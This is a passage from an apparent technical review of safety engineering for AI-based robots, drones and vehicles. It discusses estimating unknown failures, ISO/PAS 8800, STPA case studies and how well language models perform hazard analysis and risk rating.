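Although nobody can list the unknown failures, a log of known ones gives a clue to how common the rest are. If most kinds of failure in the log have occurred many times, the list is probably close to complete. If many have occurred only once, others have probably just missed being recorded. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, turns this into a number. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) analyses its error:

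share of new kinds among future failures ≈ (kinds seen exactly once)/(failures logged)

Suppose a robot fleet has logged 400 perception failures, and 12 of them were each the only one of their kind. We can then estimate that about 12/400, or 3%, of the next failures will be of a new kind. If the fleet logs 50 failures a month, it should see about three new kinds every two months. With only 12 such cases, chance could easily shift the estimate by a percentage point or more.

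The formula assumes that each failure is drawn independently from a fixed mix, but retraining changes the mix. If the software logs the same missed washing line twice, a kind of failure that has occurred once is counted as having occurred twice, and the estimate falls. The log must also be a fair sample of the failures. A robot that fails to detect someone and happens to drive past at a safe distance may record nothing.

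The result depends just as much on how the analysts define a kind of failure. If they divide "misses a seated person" according to whether the person is sitting on grass, on steps or in a wheelchair, more kinds will have only one entry. If the number of single-entry kinds rises from 12 to 60, the estimate becomes 15%, even though the failures are the same.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this effect with data from wearable motion sensors. They extend the Good–Turing idea to conditions with too few examples, as well as those with none. Sorting one set of recordings by activity gave 14 conditions. Adding sensor tilt raised this to 44, and adding movement intensity raised it to 78. They estimate that with a still finer division, about 95% of use falls under conditions with fewer than five examples.

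That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because almost any data set looks sparse if the categories are fine enough. The public recordings also came from only two people, and each five-second window overlapped the next by half, so the windows were not the independent samples the theory requires. Pal and colleagues' method is more useful for comparing two data sets divided into the same categories than for deciding whether a machine is safe.

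The estimate also treats all failures alike, so the 3% could consist entirely of harmless false alarms or could include a fatal failure. Pal and colleagues offer a version that weights each condition by its risk, but the weight for a condition nobody has encountered has to be a guess.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Seven years after Salay and colleagues' comparison, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, and an annex examines where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning. Several of its additions respond to the problems described here:

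- a model of how errors in AI systems arise and lead to unsafe behaviour
- a safety analysis of the training and test data
- a safety analysis that starts from test results, so that observed errors can lead engineers to causes nobody predicted
- the collection of data from vehicles in use
- steps for retraining a model, then validating and approving it again

Developers also derive requirements from insufficiencies found during operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). Under the specification, they therefore keep adding to the list of failures throughout a vehicle's life. This is more realistic than trying to complete the list before launch, but it doesn't help the first people who encounter an unlisted failure.

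ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis and risk analysis to the other standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes it for also assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that the existing standards do not provide that conversion for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. The maker of a pavement robot likewise cannot tell from a limit on injuries per million hours how many images of a child the detector may misread. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision since February 2026.

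For ordinary hardware and software, engineers decide what to check using fault models, which are tested accounts of how such systems fail. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that learned models have no comparable theory yet. They suggest gaining experience with learned models in uses where a failure would do little harm.

### Does a hazard analysis need the list?

A defender of HARA can reply that it works at the level of functions and never depended on a list of network failures. "Fails to detect a person" is one entry whether the cause is glare, a yellow jacket or an unlucky training run, because the resulting collision is equally severe. NHTSA's analysts likewise reduced 84 hazardous malfunctions to six hazards.

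The reply has good support. Salay and colleagues themselves argued that faults in training, however unusual, can only lead to a wrong output for some input, as most software faults do, so existing failure analysis still applies. Fu and colleagues found no extensive classification of functional insufficiencies in the literature and considered the causes too diverse for one, so they classified wrong outputs instead. Pavlitska and colleagues' HARA for neural networks covered every failure to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions in one line. Some of the discussion in Troubitsyna and colleagues' report makes a similar point, that safety belongs to the whole system and so using AI in one component should not radically change how engineers analyse it.

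The reply is right about the entry "fails to detect a person". An analyst can write it down, rate its severity and set a safety goal without knowing anything about neural networks, but the next steps are difficult.

Engineers have to estimate the frequency of a detector's misses differently from that of random hardware faults. A random hardware fault can occur at any time, so they can multiply its rate by the share of time the robot spends near people. A detector's misses are concentrated in certain conditions. If it misses people in reflective jackets, the frequency depends on how often the robot meets such people, and it will be far higher at a roadworks site than in a library.

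Engineers also need to know what causes a failure in order to choose a safety measure. Lowering the speed at dusk helps if the detector struggles in poor light, but it does not protect someone in an unusual posture at noon. A second camera helps when the first has a dirty lens, but both cameras may miss people in yellow clothing.

The largest problem is proving that the robot meets the safety goal. Suppose it detects all the people in 3,000 test encounters. By the 3/n rule, it misses fewer than one person in 1,000, provided that encounters in service resemble those in the test. But suppose that 5% of real encounters involve conditions the test left out, and that the detector misses one person in ten under those conditions. Those misses alone would amount to five per 1,000 encounters overall, five times the limit calculated from the test. A robot that meets 200 people a day would miss about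 one a day.

Pal and colleagues express the same relationship as a formula, in which B is the share of use that the data cover poorly:

overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-covered conditions + B × accuracy in poorly covered conditions

Testing measures the first accuracy well. The second is hard to measure because the data are sparse, and B depends on how the developers divide up the conditions. A team can therefore have a complete table of functional hazards and still be unable to show that it has controlled the most important one. SOTIF's search for unknown hazardous scenarios is meant to reduce B. Runtime monitors instead limit the harm from misses that nobody predicted.

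### Hazards rated one at a time

Koopman and Widen raise a different objection, which would apply even if the list were complete. They write that, in practice, car makers identify hazards, reduce the risk of each until it is acceptable, and then consider the vehicle safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to add up the risks.

Hazards that are individually rare can together cause frequent accidents. Suppose a delivery robot faces 10,000 different hazards, each of which leads to an accident once in 100 million hours. Each hazard's accident rate equals the ASIL D target for hardware failures, yet together they cause an accident every 10,000 hours. If developers find and fix 100 of them, the accident rate falls by 1%. Koopman and Widen call such a distribution "heavy-tailed" and doubt that developers can remove enough of the hazards before a vehicle goes on sale.

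Adding up the risks would still leave out some of what people mean by safety. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. If 100 people died before, including 20 pedestrians, 50 would die now, including 40 pedestrians. Pedestrians would have good reason to object. The law can also impose limits that a risk calculation would not. One manufacturer had to recall software that let its vehicles roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Koopman and Widen argue that people would probably reject such behaviour even if a study showed it prevented rear-end collisions.

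A pattern of small harms can also matter. Of the 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with San Francisco's fire department, 11 were near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. It is also one of the busiest districts for emergency calls, so the cars did not necessarily behave worse there. But a table that rates each incident separately could not reveal such a concentration. Similarly, a pavement robot that repeatedly stops on dropped kerbs could keep a wheelchair user from using the street, even though each stop injures nobody and gets a QM rating.

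Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. One would usually be a limit on total risk, and others could protect particular groups or require compliance with the law. Their definition of risk covers patterns of loss and how much these matter to the people affected. Loss includes damage to property, harm to animals and wider harm to society.

In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) reply that established definitions of risk can already cover these concerns. They argue that the new term "loss" mainly moves the complexity elsewhere, because it describes the effects of harm instead of the harm itself. They would keep the usual definition of risk and broaden "harm" to include violations of people's values, such as mobility or respect for the law.

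Nolte and colleagues may well be right that the old terms can be interpreted this broadly. But Koopman and Widen had anticipated the suggestion, and answered that companies that mainly want to comply with a standard will choose the cheapest interpretation. ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury, so a company following it has no obligation to look for violated values. A broader definition of harm also doesn't make anyone add up the hazards. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends doing so, and SORA sets a single limit for all losses of control together. Neither requires users to abandon the hazard table, and Koopman and Widen expect existing techniques for finding hazards to remain in use.

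## Analysing unsafe commands instead of failed parts

Rain misled the laser sensors of two Amazon drones flying over Oregon, and the drones cut their motors as if they had landed. An analyst who lists failed parts would anticipate this event only by thinking of that particular sensor error. It is more direct to ask when the command "cut the motors" would be dangerous, because the answer is whenever the drone is in the air.

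Analysts who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) ask this kind of question about every command in a system. Nancy Leveson began developing the method in 2004, and Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set it out in four steps:

1. Agree on the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
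3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, which are the reasons why an unsafe command might occur or a safe one might not take effect.

A loss can involve anything the people concerned value, including property or a completed mission. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment. For example, two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard. Unlike a hazard in ISO 26262, it need not involve a malfunction. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to name parts when listing hazards, because a problem such as "brake failure" is a cause of a hazard. They also recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, so that reviewers can notice what is missing.

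Each loop in the control structure has a controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, and a process that it controls. The controller chooses commands using a set of rules and a process model, which is its internal picture of the current situation. In an autonomous drone, the process model includes the world model.

### A landing drone

Consider a delivery drone that chooses its own landing spot while a remote operator supervises. The loss to prevent is an injury, and the hazard is that the drone comes within 3 metres of a person with its rotors turning. A small control structure could look like this:

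| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Approve landing, abort landing | A map drawn from the drone's world model, battery level |
| Landing software | Descend, climb, cut the motors | The world model, height above ground |

A command can be unsafe in four ways. For "descend", they could be:

| Way | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The software orders no descent although the battery is nearly empty |
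| Given | The software orders a descent while a person is on the landing spot |
| Wrong timing or order | The software orders a descent before the operator has approved the landing |
| Wrong duration | The software continues the descent after a child has run onto the spot |

Leveson and Thomas insist that each entry describe the real situation rather than what the software has recorded about it. An entry such as "the software orders a descent because it wrongly treats the spot as empty" would confuse the unsafe command with one of its causes. Analysts then invert each entry to get a requirement, for example that the software must not order a descent while a person is on the landing spot.

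Two unsafe commands show what the search for loss scenarios adds:

- The landing software orders a descent while a child is sitting on the landing spot.
- The operator fails to abort the landing while the drone is descending towards the child.

In the first case, the camera works but the detector misses the child. The landing software then applies its rules correctly to a world model that shows an empty lawn.

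The second case could have a less obvious cause than a distracted operator or a lost radio link. The control structure shows that the operator's map comes from the same world model, so even an attentive operator with a perfect link sees an empty lawn. Human supervision therefore gives no protection against this error. Sending the operator the camera image would help, unless the operator is watching twenty drones at once.

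A table of perception guidewords would include a child missing from the system's world model, but it would have no row for the operator's screen. With System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst traces how a wrong world model affects everyone who relies on it, including the operator.

### Wrong beliefs without broken parts

Leveson and Thomas call the contents of a process model "beliefs", whether the controller is a person or a computer. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs carried sensitive touchdown sensors. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, which engineers could have expected but the software requirements did not mention. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) restates the event as an unsafe command in which the computer disables the thrusters while the spacecraft is in the air.

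A controller's process model can be wrong because feedback is incorrect, late or never arrives, because the design provides no feedback, or because the controller misinterprets or ignores correct feedback. In the Tempe crash, the car's software ignored correct feedback by discarding Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. An analyst working through these causes for the command "brake" would have had a reason to ask how the software used earlier positions, although this is easier to see in hindsight.

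STPA is less helpful with the detector itself. According to Leveson and Thomas, engineers cannot prevent inadequate feedback without understanding why it occurs. Since nobody can list every reason a learned detector misses people, the loss scenario stops at "the detector misses the child", much as a HARA does.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two covered the system's development as well as its operation, and all 31 treated a trained model as a single part. Its proposed extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for collecting data and training the model, and represents the model's internal layers.

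For the landing drone, the analysis would treat the developer as a controller. "Release the new model" would be an unsafe command if the test images contained no seated children. This entry is useful because the developer can act on it without explaining the network's errors. The evidence for DeepSTPA is still limited. In a case study of an emergency brake, Qi and colleagues mainly compare the control structures, and analysts with a larger diagram do not necessarily find more causes of accidents.

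### A drone trained by trial and error

Some drones have no separate landing software to put in a diagram, because a single neural network turns sensor readings directly into movements. Such a network can be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to networks trained this way by dividing up the mission instead of the controller.

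They simulated a small quadcopter delivering a parcel in a forest, using a laser scanner, satellite positioning and motion sensors. The operating requirements set a top speed of 15 m/s and a minimum distance of 0.25 metres from obstacles. The network learned the mission as a whole. After 20 million training steps, the team split the mission into three subtasks that they could test separately: take-off and flight to the forest, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. In the obstacle avoidance subtask, the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach the other side. A separate score penalised it for passing too close.

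The team identified four unsafe commands for this subtask:

- The drone does not avoid an obstacle.
- It makes an avoidance manoeuvre when there is no obstacle.
- It avoids the obstacle too late.
- It does not steer strongly enough to keep a safe distance.

To find loss scenarios, the team added disturbances to the simulation and examined the flight paths. The full method steps through many strengths of disturbance, including sensor noise, a partly blocked view, delayed sensor data, slow motors, fog and wind. The published results cover wind and the number of trees, with 20 runs for each condition:

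| Obstacle | Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| Three trees | None | 90% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |

In the first row, the drone always got past the single tree, but it broke the minimum separation, which the team had defined as a hazard. A test that counted only successful flights would have given it a perfect score. With three trees, it came too close several times, and the team attributes the failures to avoidance that was too weak. In a 9 m/s wind, the drone steered too weakly at some moments and too strongly at others.

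The results of Senczyszyn and colleagues do not support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. The drone broke its separation limit in still air, and a 95% success rate means that one run in 20 failed. At that rate, a drone that passes ten trees an hour would fail every two hours. If each failure were a loss of control, this would be five times the rate that SORA permits even at SAIL I. The sample is also small. At 95% confidence, 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

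The simulation leaves other questions open. The team reports no results for three trees in wind, although a drone in a forest would often meet both. The 40% success rate in an 18 m/s gale, which is faster than the drone's speed limit, raises doubts about whether the simulated wind is realistic. The laser scanner also measured distances directly, so the drone did not have to recognise anything in a camera image.

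The team then added training in stronger wind and a penalty for close passes, but has not yet reported whether the retrained drone flies better. It also acknowledges that its search can miss rare cases. Still, the tests exposed the drone's weak avoidance without anyone needing to explain how the network works, which an analysis on paper could not have done.

### Air taxis between London and Silverstone

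STPA can also cover the organisations around a machine. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses electric air taxi flights between London Heliport and Silverstone Aerodrome. It assumes a pilot on board and no autonomous functions, and it does not analyse the aircraft's design. It therefore provides no evidence about learned perception, but it shows how large an STPA can become.

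The researchers worked with the UK aviation regulator, air traffic services, manufacturers, helicopter pilots, and companies that operate air taxis or landing sites. They drew five control structures, covering stages from preparing permits to landing, and found 317 unsafe commands. In the last step, they analysed the 110 highest-priority commands, identifying 377 causes and deriving 432 requirements. After removing duplicates and ranking the rest, they had 124 high-priority requirements. Existing regulations, policies and procedures did not cover 56 of these, and 27 of the 56 also applied to today's helicopter flights.

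One unsafe command is a clearance from air traffic control that sends the air taxi towards another aircraft. This can happen if the other aircraft has left its planned route and neither the controller nor the air taxi's crew knows. The researchers therefore ask for a system that alerts controllers to such deviations. An analysis of faults in the air taxi would probably have missed this event, because it can happen without any such fault. Some of the other gaps are less informative, such as the need for the regulator to train its staff adequately, which applies to any organisation and can be identified without a control structure.

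### A robot that supports patients during X-rays

MammoBot is a prototype with two robotic arms that hold patients with limited upper-body strength in position for breast screening. Staff cannot do this because of the radiation. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) worked with radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts to analyse its use. Radiologists, people with lived experience and representatives of a spinal injury charity helped design the procedure.

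The team applied five guidewords (omission, commission, early, late and value) to each step to find technical and procedural deviations, and used STPA only for the actions of radiographers and patients. In this way it identified 35 unsafe commands or other actions, 19 of which it rated as high hazards, and seven general errors that could occur at any step, such as trusting the automation too much.

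Many of the hazards arise when the equipment is working but someone acts at the wrong time. A radiographer may accept the robot's estimate of a patient's posture before it has stabilised, so the robot plans its movement from a wrong position. A patient may think the session is over and move before the arms have returned to rest. A list of failed motors and sensors would probably include neither hazard. The team added eight requirements, including a waiting period after every change of posture and a clear signal when the posture estimate is only provisional.

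This does not show that only STPA could have found these hazards. The team also used the guideword "early" to identify the risk of taking an X-ray before the patient is stable, which is one of the 35 unsafe actions. Stefanakos and colleagues believe that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards, but they did not count how many each found independently. They also worked from a model of the procedure, not observations of the robot in clinical use.

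### Ratings and priorities

STPA produces no severity, exposure or controllability ratings, so a team cannot derive an ASIL from it directly. Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts can rank the losses, and that every unsafe command traces to at least one loss. They also object to calculating probabilities for software and human errors, which do not occur at random as hardware failures do.

Ranking by loss is simple but coarse, because 200 unsafe commands that could each kill someone would all tie for first place. Elizebeth and colleagues therefore added scores for each controller's place in the hierarchy and for expert judgement, including how likely each command was. This reintroduced probability, and the experts often disagreed considerably. The researchers used a simulation that varied the scores at random to reduce the effect of these differences. A guide from VTT, a Finnish research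 centre, also includes an optional extension for setting priorities. A robot maker who needs an ASIL can instead take the hazardous events from STPA and rate them in an ordinary HARA.

### Comparisons and the time required

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students applied STPA, fault tree analysis and FMEA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students identified a larger number of distinct software safety requirements with STPA but needed more time. They found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

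Leveson and Thomas, by contrast, write that in the comparisons they know of, STPA took much less time and money than older methods. Experience may explain part of the difference, since the students were beginners. But Leveson developed the method, and the handbook gives no figures for these savings. The air taxi study supports the objection about time. Even with specialists, the team left 207 of 317 unsafe commands without loss scenarios, and one person reviewed some results for a whole organisation.

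The handbook also states that STPA found every cause that the older methods found, and more. Elizebeth and colleagues cite several studies that agree and one, by Sulaman and colleagues, that does not. It compared STPA with FMEA on a collision-avoidance system for cars and found that STPA revealed more software errors while FMEA revealed more component failures. This is a good reason to use both methods for a robot with a learned detector and ordinary motors.

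### Is the control structure complete?

Leveson and Thomas describe the four ways a command can be unsafe as "provably complete". This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But analysts can consider all four categories and still miss circumstances in which "descend" would be dangerous. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

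The diagram itself has no such check. Leveson and Thomas point out that some mistakes in it do little harm. If analysts label a command as feedback, for example, they overlook it in the third step but find it in the fourth. This does not help if the diagram omits a controller. The landing drone's control structure leaves out the customer, who might tap "deliver now" in an app while a child is sitting on the lawn.

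## Using language models to find and rate hazards

In a hazard analysis done by hand, it is especially hard to imagine enough scenarios and to rate them all by the same standard. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write text on request, might help with both.

In an early comparison from 2024, Abbaspour and colleagues had two groups of four safety engineers analyse the same automatic emergency brake. The group using a language model took 20 hours, compared with 100 for the group without one. The assisted group reportedly also found 20% more hazards, with "coverage" of 100% against 80%. The study gives no independent list of the hazards that should have been found, so the 100% seems to be the assisted group's own total. With only one group per method, differences between the engineers could also explain the results.

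### Comparing models with industrial analyses

*SAFARI* provides much better evidence. It contains 3,000 anonymised hazard analyses that certified engineers produced in workshops for real car projects. All concern the same malfunction, in which the car produces unrequested drive force, but the situations differ in manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, speed, distance and the other people present.

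The test covered nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model received a situation and three solved examples, then had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, choose the three ratings and write a safety goal. Another language model graded the written answers from 1 to 5 against the experts' versions. On a sample of 180 outputs, its grades closely matched those of certified engineers.

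These are the best scores that any of the nine models achieved, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Output | Type of score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Grade | 1.00 |
| Safety goal | Grade | 0.56 |
| Chain of events | Grade | 0.20 |
| Severity | F1 | 0.51 |
| Exposure | F1 | 0.32 |
| Controllability | F1 | 0.22 |
| ASIL | F1 | 0.26 |

The F1 score for a class is high only if the model finds most of the cases that experts put in that class and rarely puts other cases there. The table shows the unweighted average over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

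The models were very good at naming who could be hurt. *SAFARI* also describes them as generally good at writing hazardous events, but a score of 0.20 corresponds to an average grade of 1.8 out of 5. The task may partly explain the low grade. In one printed example, the experts mention a downhill road and a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model mentions a straight road and no distance. The printed scenario includes the distance but not a slope.

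Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised one model's share of correct ASILs from 24% to 53%, the highest in the study. But across all nine models, it also raised the share of ASIL A, B and C events wrongly rated QM from 15% to 41%. QM is common in the data, so a model that always answered QM would often be right but would miss every event that needs a safety requirement. Anyone choosing a model should therefore check the false QM rate before the accuracy.

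A few fixed rules also did surprisingly well. One rule rated controllability C2 if the car had no driver or the other road user was too close, and C0 otherwise. Testing each model with two prompting methods gave 18 configurations. This rule beat 13 of them on controllability, and the rules for severity beat 12 on severity.

*SAFARI* does not cover perception errors, robots or drones. Driverless machines usually get C3, so the models would have less difficulty rating controllability for them, but no less difficulty rating exposure. Stronger models than the nine tested have since appeared, so the scores are not an upper limit on what language models can do.

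### What one wrong class does

The ASIL depends on the sum of the three ratings, so a small error can matter. In another example from *SAFARI*, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h near a junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts and the model agreed on S3 and E4 but not on controllability:

| Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Any zero gives QM | QM |
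| C1 (experts) | 8 | ASIL B |
| C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| C3 (model) | 10 | ASIL D |

The model's rating was two classes too high, which raised the level to ASIL D. An error of one class would have raised it to ASIL C. A rating one class too low would have been worse, because C0 removes the safety requirement.

An error in a rating does not always change the resulting level. Leaving out the zero classes, there are 75 pairs of combinations that differ by one class in one rating. In 47 of these pairs the two levels differ, and in the other 28 both are QM. Two errors can also cancel out. If a model rates severity one class too low and controllability one class too high, the ASIL is right even though both ratings are wrong.

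### Experts also disagree

A careful engineer could defend C2 instead of the experts' C1 in this example. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers or other people involved can usually avoid the harm. Suppose the fault accelerates the car at 2 m/s² until the driver reacts, and the brakes then slow it at 6 m/s². A driver who reacts in 1 second stops after 26 metres, but one who takes 1.5 seconds needs 35 metres and reaches the crossing. C1 may still be right, because the driver is already slowing down and may react quickly, and the other person may step back.

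Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2017). Twelve engineers with car safety experience worked in three groups to rate two events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. For the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, the groups first chose ASIL A, B and C. After some members changed groups, two groups chose ASIL C and the third chose QM, three levels lower.

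The researchers then gave the groups rules for rating severity and controllability. In the last round, all three groups agreed on ASIL A for the other event, unintended braking, but they still disagreed about the collision. Some of the rules are also odd, so groups that followed them would agree on odd ratings. When the pod has strong brakes and an obstacle is less than 6 metres and less than a second away, the rules rate a collision as easier to avoid between 11 and 16 km/h (C1) than below 11 km/h (C2).

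Agreement with experts doesn't show that a model's rating is right. *SAFARI* reports that its two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations, but they had trained together and were checking existing analyses. Teams that start from scratch would probably agree less often. A model may also repeat a mistake that the experts share, and when its rating differs from theirs, the experts may have missed something.

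A language model can also give the same answer repeatedly and be wrong. Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, built an assistant that looks up passages on SORA, the drone risk assessment, and may answer only from them. They tested it on five drone operations, asking each question ten times. It chose the same regulatory pathway 83% of the time, but its majority answer was right in only 67% of cases. Its overall accuracy was 82%. These figures need some caution, because one majority answer for each of five operations would give a multiple of 20%, not 67%.

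In a separate test with questions worded like the rules, the assistant always found the right passage, but the retrieved text fully supported only half of its answers. The assistant can save applicants time searching the rules, but they still have to read the passage.

### Scenarios from incident reports

Basing invented scenarios on real incidents helps keep them realistic. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes HaGen, a tool that draws on voluntary, confidential reports that pilots, air traffic controllers and others send to NASA. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as damage to an aircraft, and HaGen returns a list of contributing factors, such as icing or a failed component, with a short account of how they led to that outcome.

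In an improved version, HaGen+, a search program chooses the factors and the language model writes only the account. The program prefers combinations with a high plausibility score, which measures how many parts of the combination have occurred before with the same outcome. For example, take icing, darkness and a communication breakdown as causes of an emergency landing. If each factor has a precedent, two of the three pairs have one, and all three together have none, the score is

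3/3 + 2/3 + 0/1 = 1.67

out of a possible 3. One precedent counts as much as a thousand, so the score is not a probability.

HaGen also links each scenario to the most similar reports in a set withheld from the model, so a reviewer can read what happened in a comparable case. The links show that something similar has occurred, but not what the model based the scenario on.

The researchers used the same 1,993 reports to measure realism. They compared the factors in each scenario with those in its closest real report, on a distance scale from 0 (identical lists) to 1 (nothing in common). HaGen's average was 0.54, which is about the distance between two lists of 14 factors that share nine. HaGen did better than random choice, but its results did not differ significantly from those of six other generators that use no language model. About 13% of HaGen's outputs were invalid, for instance because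 they had the wrong outcome. HaGen+ had none. The language model therefore mainly contributed the written account, not a better choice of factors. The models were small, and newer ones may do better.

This measure favours scenarios that resemble past events, so a new but possible hazard would score badly, as Mascia and colleagues acknowledge. The reports also over-represent events that someone noticed and survived, and the study leaves out fields describing a second aircraft. HaGen does not rate severity or predict likelihood, and Mascia and colleagues want qualified analysts to review every scenario before it enters a hazard log.

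### A longer list and its reviewers

Language models certainly make hazard lists longer. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes an STPA, the analysis of unsafe commands, that listed hundreds of potential losses and thousands of hazards with a model's help. The quality of the entries is less certain. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that when models carried out HAZOP, the guideword method, without human help, only 19% to 37% of their scenarios made sense. At five minutes each, reviewing 1,000 such scenarios would take 83 hours and leave 190 to 370 that make sense, or 13 to 26 minutes for each one kept, before anyone removes those the team already had.

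A language model can be useful even when it only repeats hazards from its training data. For example, a pavement-robot team that had never heard of the problem with reflective clothing and emergency brakes could learn of it from the output of a model trained on reports about it. It is much less clear whether a model would have identified the problem before anyone had tested reflective clothing.

A draft can also narrow what the reviewers look for. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models this with assumed numbers. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and a model finds 65%. If the engineer starts from the model's list, several effects reduce the chance of finding one of the missing hazards:

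- The list frames the problem, which leaves 80% of the engineer's ability to find other hazards.
- Most of the time goes into checking the list, which leaves 30% of that.
- The engineer drops some findings because the model did not have them, and keeps 70%.
- Managers shorten the schedule, which leaves 60%.

Multiplying these by the original 85% gives about 9%. The engineer finds 9% of the 35% that the model missed, so together they find 68%, less than the engineer would find alone. If the engineer finishes an independent analysis first and then asks the model for gaps, they find 90%. Siddique has not measured any of these effects, so the figures only illustrate the argument. But doing the independent analysis first takes little extra effort and shows exactly what the model added.

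Other tools constrain the model in different ways. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes an assistant that drafts a system description, then hazards, then ratings. An engineer corrects the description before the tool generates hazards, and reviews the hazards before the tool rates them. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to their own analysis tool and found hazards such as invented safety standards and missing records of what the model had produced. Their tool requires the model to check every command in the control structure for all four types of unsafe command. However, the model also draws the control structure, so the tool misses the commands of any controller the model leaves out.

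### Testing for hazards that a team missed

Better experiments could follow the design of a study from the neighbouring field of security. *Beyond Automation* (2026) used 20 matched pairs of people to compare searches for security weaknesses with and without access to a language model. The assisted group found 104 distinct weaknesses, including 58 that the unassisted group missed. The unassisted group found 62, including 16 that the assisted group missed. Eleven of those 16 were of high or critical severity, so the model did not simply add to what people would have found anyway.

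A similar trial for hazard analysis would give several competent teams the same machine description and the same amount of time to complete their own analysis. Some teams would then get a language model, some a second group of engineers, and some only more time. Without the last two conditions, researchers could not tell whether the model helped or whether any second look would have found the same hazards.

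Next, independent experts would merge duplicates and judge each new hazard without knowing who had found it. A security tester can often prove a weakness by exploiting it, but confirming a hazard takes other evidence, such as a simulation or a test with a dummy. The researchers would mainly compare the number of confirmed, serious hazards that the model added with the number that the second group of engineers added. To test whether a draft narrows people's thinking, they would also need to give some teams the model's list as a starting point, then count the hazards those teams missed.

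Researchers could also test a model on accidents that happened after its training data ended, by giving it the machine's design documents from before the accident. If the model listed the cause and the original team had not, that would be good evidence, from one case, that the model can find hazards people miss. The researchers would have to set the length of the list beforehand, because a list of 10,000 hazards will include the cause of almost any accident.

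## Safety measures that do not need a complete list of failures

A hazard list will leave out some perception errors, even if engineers and a language model have both worked on it. Some safety measures limit the harm from these errors anyway, because they work the same way whatever the cause. For example, a slow robot hits people less hard than a fast one, whether its detector missed them because of glare, an unusual coat or a gap in the training images. However, these measures also depend on assumptions.

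### Lower speed and mass

A moving machine's kinetic energy is ½mv², so halving its mass halves the energy, and halving its speed cuts the energy to a quarter. A 150 kg hospital robot carries about 169 joules at 1.5 metres per second and 42 joules at half that speed, when it also needs less room to stop. A speed limit, like the steering limits on the roadworks truck, requires no perception.

A speed limit has to apply all the time, because if the robot slows down only when its detector reports people, the measure still depends on the detector. Even at low speed, a heavy robot can pin someone against a wall or knock over a frail patient.

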